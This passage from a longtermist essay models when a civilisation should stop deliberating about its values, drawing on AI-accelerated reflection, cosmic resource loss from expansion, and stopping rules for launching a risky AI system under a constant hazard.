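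The historical record is longer, but it is hard to interpret. In the twentieth century, after more than two thousand years of moral philosophy, societies were still correcting errors as large as segregation. This fits a slow curve better than a fast exponential one. But a society can change long after somebody has worked out the answer. If slaveholders understood the arguments against slavery and ignored them out of self-interest, the delay was due to politics. The amount of thought going into ethics has also varied enormously over time, whereas both curves are based on steady effort.

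A list of past errors also includes only those that people have since recognised, so it can't show how many remain. We would need that number to place ourselves on either curve.

History would look like progress even if values had changed at random. In a random walk, earlier positions tend to be further from the current one. Each generation would therefore find its great-grandparents more mistaken than its parents, and would see history as a long approach to its own views. The appearance of progress is thus little evidence that values improve, though it is some evidence that they change.

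Agreement between people who started with very different views would be better evidence. If separate groups deliberated on the same questions without contact and their views converged, the speed of convergence would give some indication of how quickly deliberation improves values. A civilisation could run many such trials with AI systems as participants, but systems trained on the same texts might agree because they share the same mistakes.

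### Values that get worse

Both curves assume that V never falls, and London and Mohseni likewise leave out agents who expect their judgement to get worse. But values could deteriorate if later generations lost interest in what earlier ones had learned, if a powerful group used propaganda to reshape opinion, or if people made honest mistakes while deliberating. A reader's comment under *For A Deep Reflection* points out that every step of reasoning may contain an error, so a long chain that nobody checks against the world is likely to go wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a chain of 100 steps has only about a 37% chance of being sound. The commenter concludes that humanity should reflect while it expands into space and learn from experience. Learning from experience would help only with mistakes that people could still undo.

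A small extension of the exponential curve shows what drift does to the value of waiting. Suppose that each year deliberation removes a share k of the shortfall, while drift destroys a share d of the value already secured. Then V changes at the rate

k(1 − V) − dV,

and in the long run it approaches k/(k + d) instead of 100%. If k is 1% and d is 0.25%, the ceiling is 80%. If d is also 1%, the ceiling is 50%, and a civilisation that starts at 60% would get worse from the beginning although it was learning all the time.

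Drift does more damage when learning slows down. Suppose learning follows the power-law rate of 1/(100 + t), drift stays at 0.25% a year, and lost progress is no easier to regain than new progress is to make. Starting from 60%, V peaks at about 68% after some 90 years, then falls back to 60% after about 300 years and to 34% after 1,000. These numbers are again invented, but they show that deliberation can go on too long even with no risk of catastrophe.

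*For A Deep Reflection* has a general reply to people who doubt that reflection helps. If more reflection wouldn't improve big decisions, then less probably would, because the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. Yet few people would want governments to think less before making their most important choices. The argument has some force for a civilisation that has barely begun to reflect, but much less for one in its thousandth year of reflection, which might well have passed the optimal amount.

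The rate of drift also depends on institutions. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, proposes that society aim for a "viatopia", an intermediate state from which it is on track for a near-best future. He lists conditions that might help, including debates structured so that better arguments win over time and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. In the extended curve, better debates would raise k, and stability would lower d.

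### Speeding up deliberation with AI

MacAskill treats the long reflection as only one possible kind of viatopia, partly because he no longer assumes it has to be long. In a footnote to the newsletter version of the essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he suggests that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in every domain, would supply so much thinking that reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time". *For A Deep Reflection* says that AI-assisted reflection might achieve much more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) reports an impression that thinkers in the field now take seriously a reflection of only weeks or months.

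These claims imply very different speeds. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described AI driving a century of technological progress in a decade, a tenfold acceleration. At that pace, a 10,000-year reflection would still take 1,000 years. He also thought a thousand years of progress in a decade was possible, which would shorten the reflection to 100 years. To fit it into three months, AI would have to speed it up 40,000 times.

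How quickly deliberation improves values may depend less on the amount of thinking required than on how much of it can be done in parallel. Ten billion people deliberating for 10,000 years would do 100 trillion person-years of work. Ten trillion AI systems, each working at the pace of one person, could do the same amount in ten years, and faster systems would need less time. But they could match the result only if they could divide up the work, and one line of argument often can't proceed without the conclusion of another.

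Ethics might seem well suited to acceleration because it needs few long experiments. MacAskill expects the fastest progress in fields where people can work by thinking alone, such as mathematics, and slower progress where they have to wait for real-world results. An ideal trial of how diet affects life expectancy, for example, would take about 70 years.

Deliberation still needs people if people are to remain in charge. MacAskill stressed in the same interview that human reasoning and institutions would not speed up with the technology. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had taken place within ten years, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day. He cited Robert Kennedy's remark that with 24 hours instead of 13 days, the American side would probably have acted more aggressively. AI could therefore produce arguments faster while leaving people less time to think about each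 one.

Even a small human share of the work would limit how much AI could speed up deliberation. Suppose a deliberation would take 1,000 years without AI, and people have to do 10% of it at their own pace. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the whole process would still take 100 years. It could finish in three months only if the human share were no more than 0.025%. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law. Whether AI could cut deliberation to months therefore depends mainly on how much of it people must do themselves.

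### Learning and becoming

Torges argues that the human share is large because reflection includes both learning and becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs wherever there is a fact of the matter, and AI systems can speed it up enormously by producing evidence and arguments in parallel. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. It happens through experience and practice, which take place on the timescale of a human life.

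According to Torges, people change their values by going through the process of reflection, and being told where it ends is not a substitute. Suppose an AI system scans someone's brain, runs a vast number of simulations and reports that with enough reflection they would value a particular crystal structure above all else, or that they would give up their thirst for revenge if they became a more whole person. Even if the report were accurate, the listener would still be indifferent to crystals or still want revenge.

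Torges applies the same reasoning to predictions of a choice. If an AI tells someone "you will reflect and then choose X", the prediction becomes one of the influences on the choice, so it is accurate only if the person still chooses X after hearing it. Then either the person would have chosen X anyway, or the prediction caused the choice and the AI in effect decided for them. Either way, the person's own reflection has not gone any faster.

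This seems to conflict with Skyrms's condition for the value of thinking. If you regard a future change of mind as learning, a reliable forecast of your final view should change your current view immediately. Torges's argument holds only for changes that you do not regard as learning or do not trust. The disagreement is therefore about whether a change of values can count as a discovery.

AI could also help people come to hold the values it predicts they would reach. Along with its forecast, it could present the argument that would eventually have persuaded them, and they might find it convincing the same day. Torges allows for this kind of help and compares the AI's proper role to that of a mentor, coach, friend or artist. Good teachers can shorten the process by years, though perhaps not by centuries.

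A human life is also much shorter than the periods originally proposed. If becoming takes decades, a few months of reflection would be too short, but that doesn't support 10,000 years unless the change has to pass through many generations. This limit applies only to biological people. Digital people who thought and lived a thousand times as fast, if they existed, could go through 70 years of experience in less than a month.

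### Doubts about idealized values

Torges relies here on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value, for example one who knew all the facts and had thought everything through. The view is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about their values without requiring moral facts that hold for everyone. It would also give deliberation a fixed target. If the target existed, a sufficiently powerful AI could in principle calculate it.

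Carlsmith argues that there are many possible idealized versions of a person, and nothing picks out the right one. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of intricate mirror-like machines performing a computation he can't understand. This version warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He has no way to tell whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

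The order in which a person learned things might also change the values they ended up with. They could use their present preferences to choose a procedure for deliberating, but those conflict and may be mistaken. They could instead look for a procedure that their idealized self would endorse, but that test is too easy to pass, since someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

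In another of his examples, a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She knows exactly what she would value after reading it, but she still has to decide whether to read it.

The example is also a problem for V(t). Reading the novel would lower V by her present values but raise it by the values she would have afterwards. Without a standard independent of both, whether the change counts as drift or learning depends on which set of values we use to judge it. The curves in this section assume such a standard, because they measure every moment against a single best achievable future.

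Carlsmith thinks his plausible idealized selves can still guide him where they agree. Few of them would want to devote the universe to eating bricks, for example, so he does not conclude that all values are equally good. He treats these selves as advisers whom he may choose to follow, and trusts them less as they become more alien. He thinks some choices create a person's values instead of discovering them, and he admits that he has not fully worked out the position. If the same is true of a civilisation, some parts of its deliberation would have no answer to discover, however much computing power it has.

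### Deferring to AI advisers

People might not need to change. V(t) depends on the values humanity acts on when it commits, and humanity could follow an AI system's advice without sharing the system's outlook. Wholesale deferral could happen instantly, as Torges accepts. He also expects heavy deferral on factual questions to become normal quickly, because the systems would keep being right and people who deferred early would gain an advantage.

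On questions of value, he replies that deferral still leaves a decision to make. Somebody has to choose among a system that pursues what they would come to value, one that follows the moral facts whether they like them or not, and one that carries out their present wishes. An AI can describe what each system would do, but choosing among them requires a value judgment.

That reply is strong, but it may prove less than it seems to. Patients choose doctors without knowing much medicine, and choosing an adviser is usually easier than doing the adviser's work. But patients agree on what it means to get better, and they can see whether a doctor's other patients recover. A moral adviser has no comparable record. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, observes that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, and humans could not easily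 check the systems' answers either.

Values could also drift through deference to AI systems. If people get used to deferring because the systems are right about medicine and engineering, and competition rewards those who defer fastest, they could start deferring on moral questions too, where there is no evidence that the systems are right. Deliberation would then appear to finish in months, but V might have fallen.

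### If there are moral facts

The case for a short deliberation is much stronger if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Finding out what is valuable would then be a form of learning, and AI could speed it up along with the rest of science. Torges concedes this, provided people are interested enough in the facts to look for them.

He adds that people who learned the moral facts might not be motivated to act on them, and that some of the facts could seem alien or abhorrent at first. He imagines an AI reporting that the moral truth requires people to replace everything they hold dear with supercomputers running vast numbers of extremely happy minds. A listener who believed the report might still refuse, and on most accounts only a deeper understanding or the slow cultivation of virtue would change that. The AI would have sped up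 the discovery of moral facts, but people would still need to be persuaded to act on them unless those in charge had already agreed to follow its findings.

Even if there are no moral facts, part of deliberation is learning. Carlsmith describes a man who wants his puppy to be happy, unaware that it is a simple robot with no consciousness. The man doesn't need to change his values, only to find out what the puppy is. *For A Deep Reflection* claims more broadly that careful thought improves moral decisions even without objective morality, just as someone who wanted to make the universe beautiful would do better by thinking first, even if beauty is subjective.

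How much AI could shorten deliberation depends on how much of the moral shortfall comes from factual mistakes, which nobody has measured. Better science could quickly settle a dispute about how much hens suffer in battery cages, but not one about how much their suffering matters.

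## What waiting costs in cosmic resources

Galaxies move out of reach and stars burn unused fuel however fast people deliberate. The amounts are enormous, but λ, the resource-loss rate, measures them as a share of everything still within reach. A share is the right measure because better values or a better chance of survival would also raise the expected worth of the whole remaining future by some proportion.

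### Bostrom's comparison of delay and risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins by estimating how many lives a delay prevents. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. On the estimates he cites, an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computing operations a second out of each star, and a human brain performs 10¹⁷ a second or fewer. If computers can support minds like ours, the supercluster could run

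10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second loses about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. Even if only biological humans are possible, at ten billion to a star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

Despite the losses from delay, Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because a catastrophe could prevent humanity from ever settling the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the supercluster stays usable for just one billion years, or 10 million centuries, it could support 10⁴⁵ lives in total, or 10³⁸ per century. One percentage point of existential risk then means an expected loss of 10⁴³ lives. A delay would have to last 100,000 centuries, or 10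 million years, to lose as many. The number of lives per century cancels out of the comparison, so his very uncertain estimates of computing power don't affect it.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed. The conclusion is different for people who care only about those already alive, because many of them would die during a long delay. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, later writers mostly use the phrase for what humanity would lose if expansion failed or went badly, whereas Bostrom used it for what is lost through delay.

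### The yearly loss of galaxies

Bostrom's figure depends on how long galaxies last, but many of them will move out of reach long before their stars burn out. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, but the space between such groups is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. A spacecraft heading for a distant galaxy must cross a gap that grows as it travels, and beyond a certain distance even light will never arrive.

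*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calls the region inside this limit the "affectable universe". It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those that astronomers can in principle observe. *A Map of the Universe* also notes that we can see many galaxies we will never be able to visit or signal.

By Ord's calculation, the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times that of the radius, or 3 parts in 16.5 billion a year. That is 1 part in 5.5 billion, which Ord gives as about 1 part in 5 billion, or roughly three galaxies a year. The distances in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) imply a radius of 16.7 billion light years and therefore almost the same rate. A reasonable value for λ is thus 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a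 year.

| Length of delay | Galaxies lost (approximate) | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 3,000 | 0.00002% |
| 10,000 years | 30,000 | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 3 million | 0.02% |
| 50 million years | 200 million | 1% |
| 1 billion years | 4 billion | 20% |

At this rate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years, five times Bostrom's minimum. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be within reach.

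A civilisation whose ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only about a thousandth as much matter as one whose ships travel at nearly the speed of light, but each loses almost the same share of its reachable matter by waiting a year. Ord finds that this share is almost the same for any speed above about 2% of the speed of light.

He adds that waiting a year would make up for the lost galaxies if it improved the ships' speed, the chance of surviving to launch, or the quality of what the civilisation did in each galaxy by 1 part in 5 billion. If committing today would secure 60% of the best achievable future, deliberation would have to raise this to 60.00012% over 10,000 years, or to 60.012% over a million years, to make up for the galaxies lost.

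All of this assumes the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Ord says the measurements fit this model but do not yet exclude others. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, and λ could be much lower. If dark energy grew stronger, it could eventually tear galaxies apart and leave much less time for everything.

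### Starlight and stored matter

Stars also burn fuel inside the region that a civilisation can still reach. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate that a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its whole life. Losing the light that escapes before a civilisation arrives would matter if the civilisation could only collect starlight, but would hardly matter if it could turn matter into energy more efficiently. Ord says that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, about eighty times the share that a star radiates.

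In *Astronomical waste*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argues that if the universe is at least 10 billion years old, its accessible value can't be falling by more than about 1 part in 10 billion a year from all causes. This is plausible because a much faster process would already have used up most of that value. But Ord's rate for expansion alone is about twice as high, so Christiano's limit is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. If burning stars added a loss of 1 part in 10 billion a year to Ord's rate, the total would be about 1 part in 3 billion a year.

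Some resources may even be worth more later. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation that waited over a trillion years could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computation with the same energy. The mass of the Earth would then power more computation than burning the entire observable universe would today. Ord warns that it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such low temperatures, and notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy. If it works, a civilisation should still reach distant matter early, but it would lose nothing by leaving that matter unused for a very long time.

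### Fixed and moving end dates

Delay can also shorten the time a civilisation has to enjoy its achievements, depending on what ends the civilisation. Ord shows this with a graph in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*. The height of the curve is the value humanity produces per year, and the area under it is the total value of the future. A delay of d years moves the rest of the curve to the right and fills the gap with d more years at the present level, v₀.

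If humanity's end date is fixed, for example by the death of the Sun, those extra years displace the last d years of the future. With a final level of v_τ, the delay loses about

(v_τ − v₀) × d.

If a delay postpones humanity's end by the same amount, humanity loses none of its final years and gains about v₀ × d from the extra years. Ord's example is extinction caused by a dangerous technology, which would arrive later if progress were slower.

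To see the size of the difference, take a civilisation that produces 1 unit of value a year now and would produce 1,000 a year after committing. If it will end in exactly one million years, a delay of 10,000 years loses about 10 million units out of a billion, or 1%. With a moving end date, the same delay gains 10,000 units, or 0.001%. (All these numbers are invented.)

The 1% loss is 5,000 times what the civilisation would lose in galaxies over the same period. A fixed end date therefore matters much more than cosmic expansion if it is fairly near. If it were a trillion years away, the 10,000 years would be one part in 100 million of the future, and the loss of galaxies would be larger. The loss from a fixed end date also depends on how value changes over time. Ord suggests that value might grow with the cube of time as a civilisation spreads through space. Most of the value would then come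 late, and the proportional loss would be about four times as large as if value stayed constant.

Which case applies depends on the resource. Stars burn on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone is there to use them. But matter that a civilisation has already gathered, and uses at its own pace, lasts just as long whenever the civilisation starts using it. A later start then means a later end date, and waiting wastes almost nothing.

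But that is true only if waiting is safe. Ord notes that bringing progress forward could be good, even if the end date moved too, if it let humanity skip some risk. By the same reasoning, a delay that adds a dangerous period can be bad, but the hazard rate already accounts for that danger.

### When more resources add less value

So far, we have assumed that twice as many galaxies are twice as good. This is a natural assumption for a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible, but many people would deny that the twenty-billionth galaxy adds as much value as the first.

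Alternatively, value might rise with the number of galaxies raised to some power α below 1. The yearly loss of value is then α × λ. If α is 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, the affectable universe would be about seven times as valuable as the Local Group, compared with some 360 million times on the proportional view. A year of delay would lose 1 part in 50 billion of the value, and a billion years would lose about 2%.

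On some views, the loss from waiting would be close to zero. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that values knowledge only when all its members can share it. The expansion of the universe will eventually cut distant groups of galaxies off from one another, so this civilisation would gain little from settling beyond the largest cluster that gravity holds together. If it were content with the Local Group, losing the rest would not matter to it.

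Bostrom thinks his argument still holds if value is only partly additive, for example because diversity matters and is harder to increase in a large population. If half of the achievable value came from the Local Group and the other half rose in proportion to the remaining galaxies, a year's delay would lose about 1 part in 10 billion, while a catastrophe would destroy both halves. When value grows more slowly than resources, delay therefore loses less relative to the risk of catastrophe, which strengthens Bostrom's case for putting safety first. Someone unsure which view is right can use λ as a cautious estimate of the loss, since the loss would exceed λ only if value rose faster than resources.

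### Rivals for the same galaxies

Another civilisation could claim the resources before humanity arrives. Bostrom acknowledges that the larger the region, the less confident we can be that nobody else will have settled part of it by then. Sandberg and colleagues argue that civilisations that start early can claim more space and shut out later ones, although this depends on whether they can defend it.

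A rough calculation shows how much expanding rivals could add to what humanity loses by waiting. Suppose they surround humanity, everyone travels at nearly the speed of light, and humanity would meet them one billion light years away if it set out today. If humanity waits a year, the rivals advance another light year and the two sides split the remaining gap, so humanity's frontier ends up half a light year closer to home. Ignoring the expansion of space, humanity loses 1.5 parts in a billion of the volume, or 1 in about 670 million.

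That is about eight times λ, but still small. A delay of 10,000 years would lose 0.0015% of humanity's share, and a delay of a million years would lose 0.15%. If the rivals were close enough to put the frontier only 100 million light years away, a million-year delay would lose 1.5%. The loss would be smaller if the rivals used their galaxies well, perhaps better than a humanity that had committed to poor values.

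Rivals on Earth are a more serious problem, since a faction that launched probes early might claim nearly all the reachable galaxies. But the chance of that is already part of h, not λ.

### The break-even hazard rate

Each year a civilisation waits, it loses a fraction h of its expected future to the risk of catastrophe and a fraction λ of its reachable resources. The loss from catastrophe is larger whenever h is greater than λ, which is about 1 in 5 billion a year, or 1 in 50 million a century. For this comparison, h includes only the risk that committing would remove.

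A civilisation facing a constant hazard at the break-even rate would survive for 5 billion years on average, longer than the Earth has existed. Ord puts the lifespan of a typical species at roughly one million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 1 in a million a year, 5,000 times the break-even rate. Even a hazard of 1 in 100 million a year, low enough for a million-year reflection, is 50 times too high for the loss of galaxies to be the main drawback of waiting.

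The threshold rises to about 1 in 670 million a year with the distant rivals described above, and to about 1 in a million if humanity has a fixed end date a million years away. It falls to 1 in 50 billion if value grows only as the 0.1 power of resources. A hazard of 0.1% a year outweighs the loss from delay in all of these cases. About six seconds at that hazard carries the same expected loss as a year of cosmic expansion.

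## When to stop under a constant risk of catastrophe

Moral deliberation has no standard formula for when to stop, but a closely related problem does. Suppose a civilisation can build an AI system that would protect it from every other danger but might destroy it. Waiting gives engineers time to make the system safer but leaves the civilisation exposed to war and disease for longer.

### Binder's rule for a risky launch

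Binder's 2021 model reduces this problem to two quantities. The background hazard, h, is the chance per year that a catastrophe strikes before the launch, and p(t) is the chance that a system launched at time t works as intended. Humanity achieves its full potential if the system works and goes extinct if it fails. The aim is to maximise the chance of success.

For a launch at time t to succeed, humanity must first survive until t, which has probability e^(−ht), and the system must then work. The overall chance of success is

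W(t) = e^(−ht) · p(t).

Waiting a little longer raises p at the yearly rate p′, but it also puts the existing chance of success at risk, at the yearly rate h·p. Differentiating W gives

W′(t) = e^(−ht) · [p′(t) − h·p(t)],

so waiting helps as long as p′ is greater than h·p. At the best launch date the two are equal, which means that

p′/p = h.

Humanity should therefore wait until the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success falls to the yearly chance of catastrophe. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, it is worth waiting a year to raise the chance of success from 90% to 90.2%, but not to raise it to only 90.05%.

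In Binder's example, the launch risk, 1 − p, falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. If q is the launch risk, a year's wait raises p by about 0.1·q, and the rule becomes

0.1·q = 0.001·(1 − q).

The solution is q = 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to that level. The initial risk affects only the launch date. The wait is about 30 years if the risk starts at 20%, and about 39 years if it starts at 50%.

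The acceptable risk also depends on whose survival counts. A government that sees a 1% annual chance of its own destruction would launch once the launch risk fell to about 9%. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore do harm. If the technique cut the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

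Under a constant hazard, humanity should eventually launch, however dangerous the system is. Even if p never rose above 10%, launching would be better than waiting indefinitely, because a catastrophe would be certain to come eventually.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies a version of the rule to an AI laboratory considering a pause. A month of safety research removes a proportion m of all the hazard still ahead, A, while the laboratory's existing systems carry a hazard of w a month. A short pause is worthwhile if m·A is greater than w. Gan takes the inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates. At the start, m is about 8.6%, A is 1.386 (equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe) and w is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.12 of hazard and adds 0.002. Near the end of the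 18-month period modelled, a pause does more harm than good, because the current system is already dangerous and little hazard remains for further research to reduce.

Gan says this condition is the same as Binder's. The two conditions give the same result in Binder's example, where all the remaining hazard comes from a single launch. If m is 10% and w is 0.1%, m·A equals w when A is 0.01, which is again a launch risk of about 1%.

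*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the same comparison without equations. If AI alignment research has diminishing returns, a year of it will eventually remove less risk than other technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, add in that year. The paper therefore argues that a delay of hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise.

### Adapting the rule to values

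Binder's model counts every success as equally good, but humanity might survive and then waste most of its future on the wrong goals. The rule can be adapted to this problem by replacing p(t) with V(t), the value of commitment, and adding the resource-loss rate, λ. Binder does not propose this adaptation. The expected value of committing at time t becomes

e^(−(h + λ)t) · V(t),

and the same differentiation as before gives the condition for stopping:

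V′/V = h + λ.

A civilisation should keep deliberating as long as another year would improve V by a larger percentage than it expects to lose in that year. Ord's account of the expanding universe gives a yearly loss, λ, of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so λ matters in practice only when the yearly risk of catastrophe, h, is almost zero.

The stopping condition does not depend on the size of the future. If the future were a trillion times larger, another year of deliberation would gain a trillion times as much and put a trillion times as much at risk. Under this rule, people who argue from the size of the stakes that humanity should think for a very long time, or that it should hurry, also need a claim about how fast values improve or how dangerous the wait is.

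The adaptation assumes that h is constant, that a catastrophe is worth 0, and that committing ends the danger. It does not address which risks end with commitment or what to do if the hazard changes over time.

When V is zero or negative, it is safer to write the condition as V′ = (h + λ)·V. If V is negative, the right-hand side is negative too, so waiting is better than committing as long as V is not falling. A civilisation whose present values would produce a world worse than extinction should not commit to them, however high the hazard.

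The condition can also pick out a peak in expected value that is not the highest one. Suppose V will stay at 50% for a century and then jump to 90% when somebody has an important idea. During that century V′ is zero, so a civilisation that looked only one year ahead would commit immediately. But with a hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting for the idea has an expected value of about 81%, and waiting would still be better than committing immediately if the idea were 580 years away. This problem does not arise on the exponential and power-law curves, because V′/V falls steadily and there is only one peak.

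No curve can justify waiting for ever under a constant hazard. Since V is at most 1, committing after t years has an expected value of at most e^(−ht), and this must be greater than V(0), the value of committing now. The stopping time therefore cannot be later than

ln(1/V(0)) / h,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If committing now would secure 50% of the best achievable future, the limit is 69 years at a hazard of 1% a year, 693 years at 0.1% and about 6,930 years at 0.01%. A 10,000-year deliberation could be worthwhile for this civilisation only if the hazard were below about 1 in 14,400 a year, however much it learned.

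### Stopping times on an exponential curve

To find the best stopping time, and not just a limit, we have to assume a particular curve. As an illustration, let

V(t) = 1 − 0.5 · e^(−kt),

with k at 1% a year and λ small enough to ignore. Committing now would secure half of the best achievable future, and each year of deliberation removes about 1% of the remaining shortfall.

If s is the shortfall at some moment, then V is 1 − s and V′ is k·s. The stopping condition becomes

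k·s / (1 − s) = h,

which gives

s = h / (k + h).

At a hazard of 1% a year, the civilisation should stop deliberating once its shortfall is 50%. Its shortfall is already 50%, so it should commit at once. At a hazard of 0.1%, it should deliberate until the shortfall falls to 9.1%, which takes about 170 years. At 0.01%, it should deliberate until the shortfall falls to 1%, which takes about 392 years.

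The shortfall at which a civilisation should stop deliberating depends only on the learning rate and the hazard. A civilisation that started with a shortfall of 90% would need about 229 years to reach the stopping point of 9.1%, and one that started at 20% would need about 79. One already below 9.1% should not wait at all.

At a hazard of 0.1% a year, deliberating for 170 years has an expected value of about 77% of the best achievable future, compared with 50% for committing immediately. The chance of a catastrophe during those years is about 16%. The exact stopping date matters fairly little, since the expected value is 74% after 100 years and 75% after 250. After 1,000 years, a surviving civilisation would have almost perfect values, but the expected value is only 37%, which is worse than not deliberating at all.

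A civilisation that learns more slowly does not necessarily need to deliberate for longer. At a hazard of 0.1% and with the same 50% starting shortfall, the stopping times for different learning rates are as follows.

| Learning rate, k (illustrative) | Best length of deliberation | Shortfall at stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0 years | 50% |
| 0.3% a year | 231 years | 25% |
| 1% a year | 170 years | 9.1% |
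| 10% a year | 39 years | 1.0% |

Very fast learners can stop early because they have little left to learn, and very slow learners should stop early because the danger outweighs what they would gain. On these assumptions, no learning rate justifies waiting longer than about 232 years. Someone who thinks moral progress is extremely slow therefore has a reason to expect less from deliberation, and perhaps to deliberate for less time.

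A civilisation may also doubt that deliberation works. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that k is 1% and a 50% chance that it would learn nothing, and it could not tell which was true while deliberating. Its expected V would then rise only from 50% towards 75%. The best length of deliberation falls from 170 years to about 130, so some delay is still worthwhile even with serious doubt about moral progress.

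Drift has the same effect on the rule as a higher hazard. If it destroys a share d of V each year, the civilisation should stop when V reaches

k / (k + d + h).

With k at 1%, d at 0.25% and h at 0.1%, that is about 74%, compared with 91% without drift. The best time to stop deliberating would therefore come earlier if a society became more dangerous or worse at remembering what it had learned, and in both cases it would end up with worse values.

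A catastrophe's value also need not be 0. If the likely catastrophe were a permanent dystopia as bad as the best future is good, its value would be −1, and each year of waiting would put more at risk. On the same exponential curve, with a hazard of 0.1% and no drift, the civilisation should then accept a shortfall of 18% and stop after about a century.

The rule for values can also be combined with Binder's original rule. Suppose launching an AI system would fix humanity's values, so that the expected value of a launch is e^(−ht) · p(t) · V(t). If λ is negligible, the proportional gains in safety and in values simply add up:

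p′/p + V′/V = h.

In Binder's example, if the launch risk starts at 20%, it is best to launch after about 30 years. But if values also improve along the exponential curve, the best date is again about 170 years away. By then the launch risk is practically zero, and the remaining reason to wait is the improvement in values. A laboratory that considered only technical safety would launch about 140 years too early, assuming that the launch would fix everyone's values in place.

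### Proportional and fixed losses

London and Mohseni's stopping rule compares each expected gain with a fixed cost. Under a constant risk of catastrophe, however, the expected loss from deliberating for another year is h·V, which grows as deliberation succeeds.

At a hazard of 0.1%, the civilisation on the exponential curve starts with an expected loss of 0.05 percentage points a year. The loss rises to about 0.09 points a year by the time V reaches 91%. If the civilisation wrongly assumed that the loss would stay at 0.05 points, it would deliberate for 230 years instead of 170. On the power-law curve with the same starting shortfall, the same assumption would lead it to deliberate for 216 years instead of 150.

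The stakes also affect the two rules differently. Suppose the only cost of deliberation were the salaries of the people doing it. Doubling the value of the future would double the gain from every improvement but leave the salaries unchanged, which would justify about 69 more years of work on the exponential curve. Since humanity's future could be vast, a fixed cost like this would hardly ever be a good reason to stop. When the loss is instead proportional to the value of the future, doubling that value does not change the stopping time.

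For the same reason, we can learn little about how long humanity should deliberate from how much it spends on moral philosophy. Even if it spent almost nothing, the risk of catastrophe could still reduce the expected value of its future by a tenth of a percent every year.

### Slow progress in a very safe world

A curve with the same starting point and initial slope can lead to very different stopping times. Take the power law

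V(t) = (50 + t) / (100 + t),

again as an illustration. It starts at 50%, and its proportional yearly gain also starts at 1%, but progress then slows. The stopping condition is

50 / [(100 + t)(50 + t)] = h + λ.

The last row of the table assumes that there is no hazard and that the only loss comes from the expansion of the universe.

| Yearly loss (illustrative except λ) | Stopping time, exponential | Shortfall at stopping | Stopping time, power law | Shortfall at stopping |
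|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1% | 0 years | 50% | 0 years | 50% |
| h = 0.1% | 170 years | 9.1% | 150 years | 20% |
| h = 0.01% | 392 years | 1.0% | 633 years | 6.8% |
| λ only | about 1,700 years | practically zero | about 500,000 years | 0.01% |

At a hazard of 0.1%, the slower curve leads to a slightly shorter deliberation, because after 150 years further improvement no longer justifies the danger. At 0.01%, it leads to a longer one. With λ alone, its stopping time is nearly 300 times that of the exponential curve.

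When the yearly loss is small, making it ten times smaller adds only about 230 years to the stopping time on the exponential curve. On the power-law curve, the same reduction multiplies the stopping time by about 3.2, so the difference between the two stopping times keeps growing as the world becomes safer.

The contrast is greater for an even slower curve with a shortfall of 0.5/√(1 + t/50), which also starts at 50% with a proportional gain of 1% a year. The stopping time is about 129 years at a hazard of 0.1%, but about 4.3 million years when the hazard is λ alone. Since early progress hardly distinguishes such curves, a civilisation could agree on how fast it was learning and still not know whether to deliberate for centuries or for hundreds of millennia.

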